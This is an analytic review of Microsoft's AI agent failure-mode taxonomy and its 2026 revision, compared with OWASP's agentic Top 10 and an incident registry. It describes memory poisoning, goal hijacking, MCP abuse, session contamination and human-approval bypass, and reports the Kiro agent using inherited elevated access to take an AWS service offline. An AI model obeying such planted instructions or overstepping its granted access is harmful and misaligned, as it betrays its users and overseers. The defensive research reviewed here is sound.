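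Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, poisoned an assistant's memory with false statements that contained no instructions, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. A screening system that was good at catching injections blocked none of the 360 false memories, and the assistant's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A filter cannot tell from the wording alone that a number is wrong. Microsoft's poisoned email contained an instruction, so a filter would have had a better chance of catching it.

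**Memory hardening** has produced better results. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on ten models, including GPT-4o. Without a defence, 63% of responses to poisoned memories matched what the attacker wanted. Checking each new memory for consistency before saving it reduced this to 20%, and combining checks at storage and retrieval reduced it to 11%. Accuracy on clean tasks hardly changed. The consistency check did worst on dormant poison, which has no effect until a particular subject comes up. It let 28% of those attacks succeed, compared with 5% of the more direct ones. The instruction in Microsoft's experiment was dormant, because it applied only to emails about code.

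Torres and colleagues tested a combination close to Microsoft's two proposals on assistants much like Microsoft's. One set of checks filtered what the assistant saved, and another screened memories when it retrieved them. In the strictest version, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded with three of the models and 20% with the fourth, a small Llama model. The assistants lost little usefulness. But the attackers did not know about the defence and did not try to get around it.

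A rule that distrusted memories from outside the company but trusted those from coworkers would have let through the poisoned email that Bryan and colleagues print, which appears to come from a coworker. Distrusting sources can also exclude correct information. Karunanidhi tested a system that ranked memories partly by how trustworthy their source was. At its default setting, this made no measurable difference. A stronger setting restored much of the lost accuracy, but accuracy fell to 4% when the correct answers themselves came from untrusted sources. This would be a serious problem for an email assistant, because much of what it needs to remember arrives by email. In its launch post, Microsoft suggested the gentler restriction of controlling the structure and format of stored items. The assistant could then save a name or a deadline, for example, but not a free-form rule about what to do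 with future messages.

Most of the mail an assistant reads is harmless, so a defence's effect on ordinary use matters as much as its success against attacks. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four defences on ordinary conversations with no attacker. None measurably reduced accuracy, and all four together increased the amount of text the models had to process by 4.5%. But a filter on retrieved memories withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and a reviewer who examined 50 of the rejected memories found good reason to reject only two. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found that the threshold for such a filter could be strict enough to block every entry or loose enough to let subtle attacks through.

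Interface design may help less than one would expect. In tests described by Princeton University, an agent that handles cryptocurrency asked the user for permission but offered the attacker's address as the default. A confirmation screen for the email assistant would have to show both the address and where it came from. Users also depend on the agent to tell them what it is doing. Zhang and colleagues found that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, often revealed the attack when a user was present because it described its steps at length. They expect such attacks to become harder to notice as agents learn to describe less of what they do.

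**Isolation and control of execution flow** do not depend on recognising the poisoned memory. If ordinary software had blocked the assistant from sending mail outside the company, the forwarding would have failed even with the instruction in memory. Such a rule would not stop a false memory from corrupting the assistant's replies, and Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions make an agent less useful. The loss depends on the agent's job, since an assistant that answers questions about internal code can probably do without outside addresses, but one that works for a sales team cannot.

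## How was it received, and what did the 2026 revision change?

Lemos (2025), in *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* for the security news site Dark Reading, led with the ten novel failure modes. But Pete Bryan told the site that the most immediate problems were agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, human-in-the-loop bypass and memory poisoning. The taxonomy classes only agent compromise as novel and the other three as existing.

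Bryan's answer is the closest the team came to a ranking in 2025. Bryan added that priorities depend on the agents a company uses, and that it is best to address most of these problems early in the design. Developers should decide which components may trust one another and treat a model's output as cautiously as data from users.

Researchers have mostly cited the taxonomy without examining it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) cites its 27 categories. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes it alongside OWASP's work and MAESTRO, a framework for finding threats in multi-agent systems. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) lists the taxonomy among the work it builds on. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of whether the list is complete,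 whether its categories are distinct, or how often each failure occurs.

The closest thing to criticism comes from Wang and colleagues, who write that Microsoft's red team anticipated failures rather than observed them. In their view, categories drawn from threat models describe what a system might do, but not which breakdowns recur in use. To check their own list of failure modes, they drew a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over. They found 23 that belonged in the collection, and all 23 fitted the existing modes. Someone could check Microsoft's taxonomy in a similar way by sorting Wang and colleagues' 695 incidents under its 27 headings, to see how many fit none of them and how many fit several. This would test only part of the taxonomy, because Wang and colleagues excluded failures that did not arise between an agent and a person.

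Baek and colleagues similarly point out that, across the field, a listed threat has not necessarily been tested. They examined 22 studies that attacked agents and released code, prompts or data. Most of the attacks targeted an agent's reasoning, memory or tools, usually in a system with a single agent. Five of Microsoft's six novel security modes mainly concern systems with several agents, for which that sample provides less evidence.

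### The OWASP Top 10

In December 2025 OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Security teams already used OWASP's other Top 10 lists as a baseline. Even Microsoft's guide to securing agents built with Copilot Studio, *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, follows OWASP's ten risks rather than the company's own 27 failure modes.

The two lists are not independent. Members of Microsoft's AI Red Team reviewed OWASP's list before publication, and Bryan and Daniel Jones, another of the whitepaper's authors, sat on an OWASP expert review board. Agreement between the lists is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Going by their definitions, they match roughly as follows:

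| OWASP risk | What happens | Closest failure modes in Microsoft's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Planted instructions redirect an agent's goals or plans | Indirect prompt injection, agent compromise |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe way | Function compromise, excessive agency |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits permissions that an agent has inherited | Incorrect permissions |
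| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, plugin or agent is malicious or altered | Function compromise (in part) |
| Unexpected code execution | Code runs where it should not | Insufficient isolation |
| Memory and context poisoning | False stored content affects later actions | Memory poisoning, knowledge base poisoning |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone fakes, intercepts or changes messages between agents | Agent impersonation |
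| Cascading failures | One fault spreads across agents and tools | No close match |
| Human–agent trust exploitation | A person trusts an agent too much and approves something unsafe | Human-in-the-loop bypass, insufficient intelligibility |
| Rogue agents | An agent drifts, or an attacker takes it over | Agent compromise (only if there is an attacker) |

OWASP's list has an entry for faults that spread through a system, which version 1.0 of Microsoft's taxonomy lacks. Microsoft covers more of the harm agents can do without a security breach, such as a calendar agent that favours American staff, a user who grows attached to a chatbot, or a company that forgets how to produce its accounts. OWASP's ten risks include nothing close to these. A security team may not need such entries, but a team responsible for an agent's wider effects would.

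*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats, and OWASP's agentic security initiative came first with 65.3% coverage. The paper also reports that no framework covered the majority of any category of threats. Both statements can be true only if the percentage is something other than the share of threats covered, perhaps the share of the maximum score. The list of threats is also a doubtful standard, since it began as about 1,700 suggestions from a generative AI model, which a certified professional then reviewed. A high score therefore shows agreement with that list rather than with the failures that organisations experience.

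### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses OWASP's list to classify 487 records of incidents, vulnerabilities and demonstrations that became public between 2022 and September 2026. It gives 451 of them at least one OWASP code and marks the other 36 as outside OWASP's scope, mostly because they involved machines that do not use generative AI.

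Of the 451 coded records, 350 have more than one code. OWASP's categories therefore overlap, as Microsoft's do, and Kumar and colleagues handle this by allowing several labels per record. Every record in scope received a code, but this is weak evidence that OWASP's list is complete, because the researchers wrote rules for assigning codes, and 175 records got theirs from those rules alone.

The registry also separates harm that occurred from harm that someone showed to be possible. In June 2025, two months after Microsoft's whitepaper, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything. Kumar and colleagues record this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. Vulnerability reports and research demonstrations account for 285 records, only five of which involved real harm. The other 202 records are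 attacks in the wild and accidents, and 179 of them involved real harm. Microsoft could add a similar label to each of its failure modes, so readers would know whether anyone had seen it happen.

Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts are not failure rates. The registry contains only what people chose to publish, one researcher's website supplies the largest block of records, and people seldom report safeguards that work. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

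### What version 2.0 added

Microsoft released version 2.0 of the taxonomy on 4 June 2026 and attributes the revision to four developments. The first was the sudden popularity of open-source agents, especially OpenClaw, which appeared in January 2026 and received more than 336,000 stars on GitHub. An audit soon found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Within a week, more than 1,800 exposed copies were leaking credentials, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, including password stealers disguised as trading bots.

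Another was the spread of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), now the usual standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. In 2025 the public register of software vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for MCP software. Companies had also begun to use agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person does. Version 1.0 did not cover these agents separately. Finally, the red team had spent twelve months attacking agents that were already in use.

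The revision adds seven failure modes:

- **Agentic supply chain compromise.** An attacker tampers with something the agent takes from outside, such as a plugin, a prompt template or the description of a tool. The harmful part may be a sentence in ordinary English, so a search for malicious code could miss it.
- **Goal hijacking.** Instructions that look like part of a legitimate task replace the agent's final goal, although the attacker never fully takes over the agent.
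- **Inter-agent trust escalation.** A compromised agent makes false claims about its identity or permissions, and the agent that hands out the work accepts them without checking.
- **Computer-use agent visual attack.** An agent reads instructions on a screen or in an image that a person would not notice.
- **Session context contamination.** An attacker introduces material early in a long session that biases the agent's later decisions, without any single step setting off a safety control.
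- **MCP and plugin abuse.** An attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools. For example, a malicious server might override the instructions of a trusted one.
- **Capability or architecture disclosure.** An agent reveals how it works, such as the names of its tools or the structure of its system prompt. For a chatbot this is mostly embarrassing, but for an agent it can help an attacker plan the next step.

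Several of these refine older entries. Microsoft presents MCP and plugin abuse as an update of function compromise, which it described before the industry settled on common protocols. Goal hijacking is close to agent misalignment, one of the eight effects in version 1.0. The visual attack is the one Microsoft says has no meaningful precedent in version 1.0, though hidden text on a screen is arguably a form of indirect prompt injection.

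The new entries also overlap with one another. If someone plants an instruction in an MCP tool's description and uploads the tool to a public registry, the attack is both a supply chain compromise and MCP abuse. A team that counts its failures by category would need a rule for such cases.

The revision brings Microsoft's list closer to OWASP's. Goal hijacking, supply chain compromise, inter-agent trust escalation and MCP abuse all have close counterparts in the Top 10 that OWASP published six months earlier. Both groups may have seen the same attacks, or the people who worked on both lists may have brought ideas from one to the other.

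Microsoft describes only additions to the list of failure modes, and does not mention dropping, merging or moving any of the original 27. If all of them remain, version 2.0 has 34. The announcement does not give a total or assign most of the new modes to the old categories. It describes supply chain compromise as novel, but does not specify whether session context contamination, for example, is novel or existing.

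### What a year of red teaming found

The red team got past human approval steps more consistently than it exploited any other failure mode. Its most reliable way into a system was indirect prompt injection, which it often combined with memory poisoning. As in the email experiment, the effects of a single successful injection carried over into later sessions.

Session context contamination worked well and was hard to detect. No single message looked suspicious, so detecting it required analysing the agent's behaviour over the whole session, which most of the systems could not do. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details the agent had revealed about itself, often because the red team simply asked.

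These results support three of the four priorities that Bryan gave Dark Reading in May 2025. Microsoft does not report how often the fourth, agent compromise, occurred. The agreement would be more convincing if someone else had done the testing, because a team that expects certain attacks to work will probably try them more often.

Microsoft gives the frequencies only in words, such as "high" and "very high". It does not say how many systems the team attacked or how many attempts it made, although in January 2025 members of the same team published how many operations the team had run and how many products it had tested. "High frequency" could mean that an attack worked on most systems, or that it turned up in most engagements because the team always tried it. The findings are useful for deciding what to test first, but a company cannot use them to estimate how likely its own agent is to fail.

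Microsoft also writes that the year's work proved some of the original predictions wrong, but does not say which. This omission is more serious than the missing counts, because a company with limited time would benefit from knowing which failure modes matter less than the team expected. For instance, the announcement contains no results for agent injection, agent provisioning poisoning or multi-agent jailbreaks. These attacks may have failed in practice, or the team may not have tried them.

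In April 2026 Bryan and other whitepaper authors contributed to a Microsoft Research post on red-teaming a network of agents. The June announcement does not connect that work to the revision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both the post and the taxonomy in its references. In the trade press, CSO Online's *Microsoft identifies seven new ways AI agents can be hacked* (2026) repeats the seven definitions and Microsoft's advice without adding details or independent comment.

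Schroeder de Witt and colleagues attribute the 27 categories in version 1.0 to red-teaming exercises, but Microsoft now calls that version largely forward-looking, which supports Wang and colleagues' description. Citing the original 27 categories as red-team findings overstates the evidence for them.

### New defences, and what the revision leaves out

Microsoft recommends four new groups of defences. For the supply chain, it advises companies to keep an inventory of everything an agent relies on, including plugins, MCP servers, prompt templates and tool descriptions. They should verify where each component came from, scan descriptions for hidden instructions, and lock the version in use so that a supplier cannot change it unnoticed. In effect, companies should review tool descriptions as carefully as code.

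When several agents work together on high-risk tasks, each should prove its identity cryptographically. An agent that assigns work should not grant extra permissions merely because another agent claims a certain role. Microsoft warns that this defence and those for the supply chain are hard to add to a running system.

Microsoft recommends that the system split a compound action into its parts before asking a human to approve it, and describe each part from the actual tool calls rather than the agent's own account. Actions that are hard to reverse should need stricter approval. These measures would also address the whitepaper's example of a user who approves an email without seeing the recipients or the contents.

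To protect long sessions, Microsoft advises developers to record where each piece of text came from, keep trusted instructions apart from retrieved material, and limit how much outside content can influence one session. The last measure makes an agent less useful if it has to read a lot of outside content, as a research assistant does. Microsoft reports no tests of these defences in the announcement. It offers no specific defence against visual attacks or the disclosure of system details, and only tells teams to test for them.

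All seven additions concern security. Microsoft says the new version draws on a year of experience, but it reports no findings about the eleven safety failure modes in version 1.0. This may be because it relied on red teaming. A red team can find out in days whether an agent obeys a hidden instruction, but it is poorly placed to discover that a company's staff no longer know how to do its accounts, a problem that may take years to emerge.

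Accidents make up a large part of the harm on public record. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 336 records involve a generative AI system that took an action itself. Real harm occurred in 81 of them, and 34 of those 81 involved no attacker. This share depends on what people report, so it does not show how common accidents are. Kumar and colleagues found the same gap in InjecAgent, whose 1,054 security tests for agents all involve an attacker.

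Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 accident in which Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and took an AWS cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Version 1.0 has a suitable entry, "incorrect permissions," but the 2026 announcement does not indicate how often that failure occurs without an attacker.
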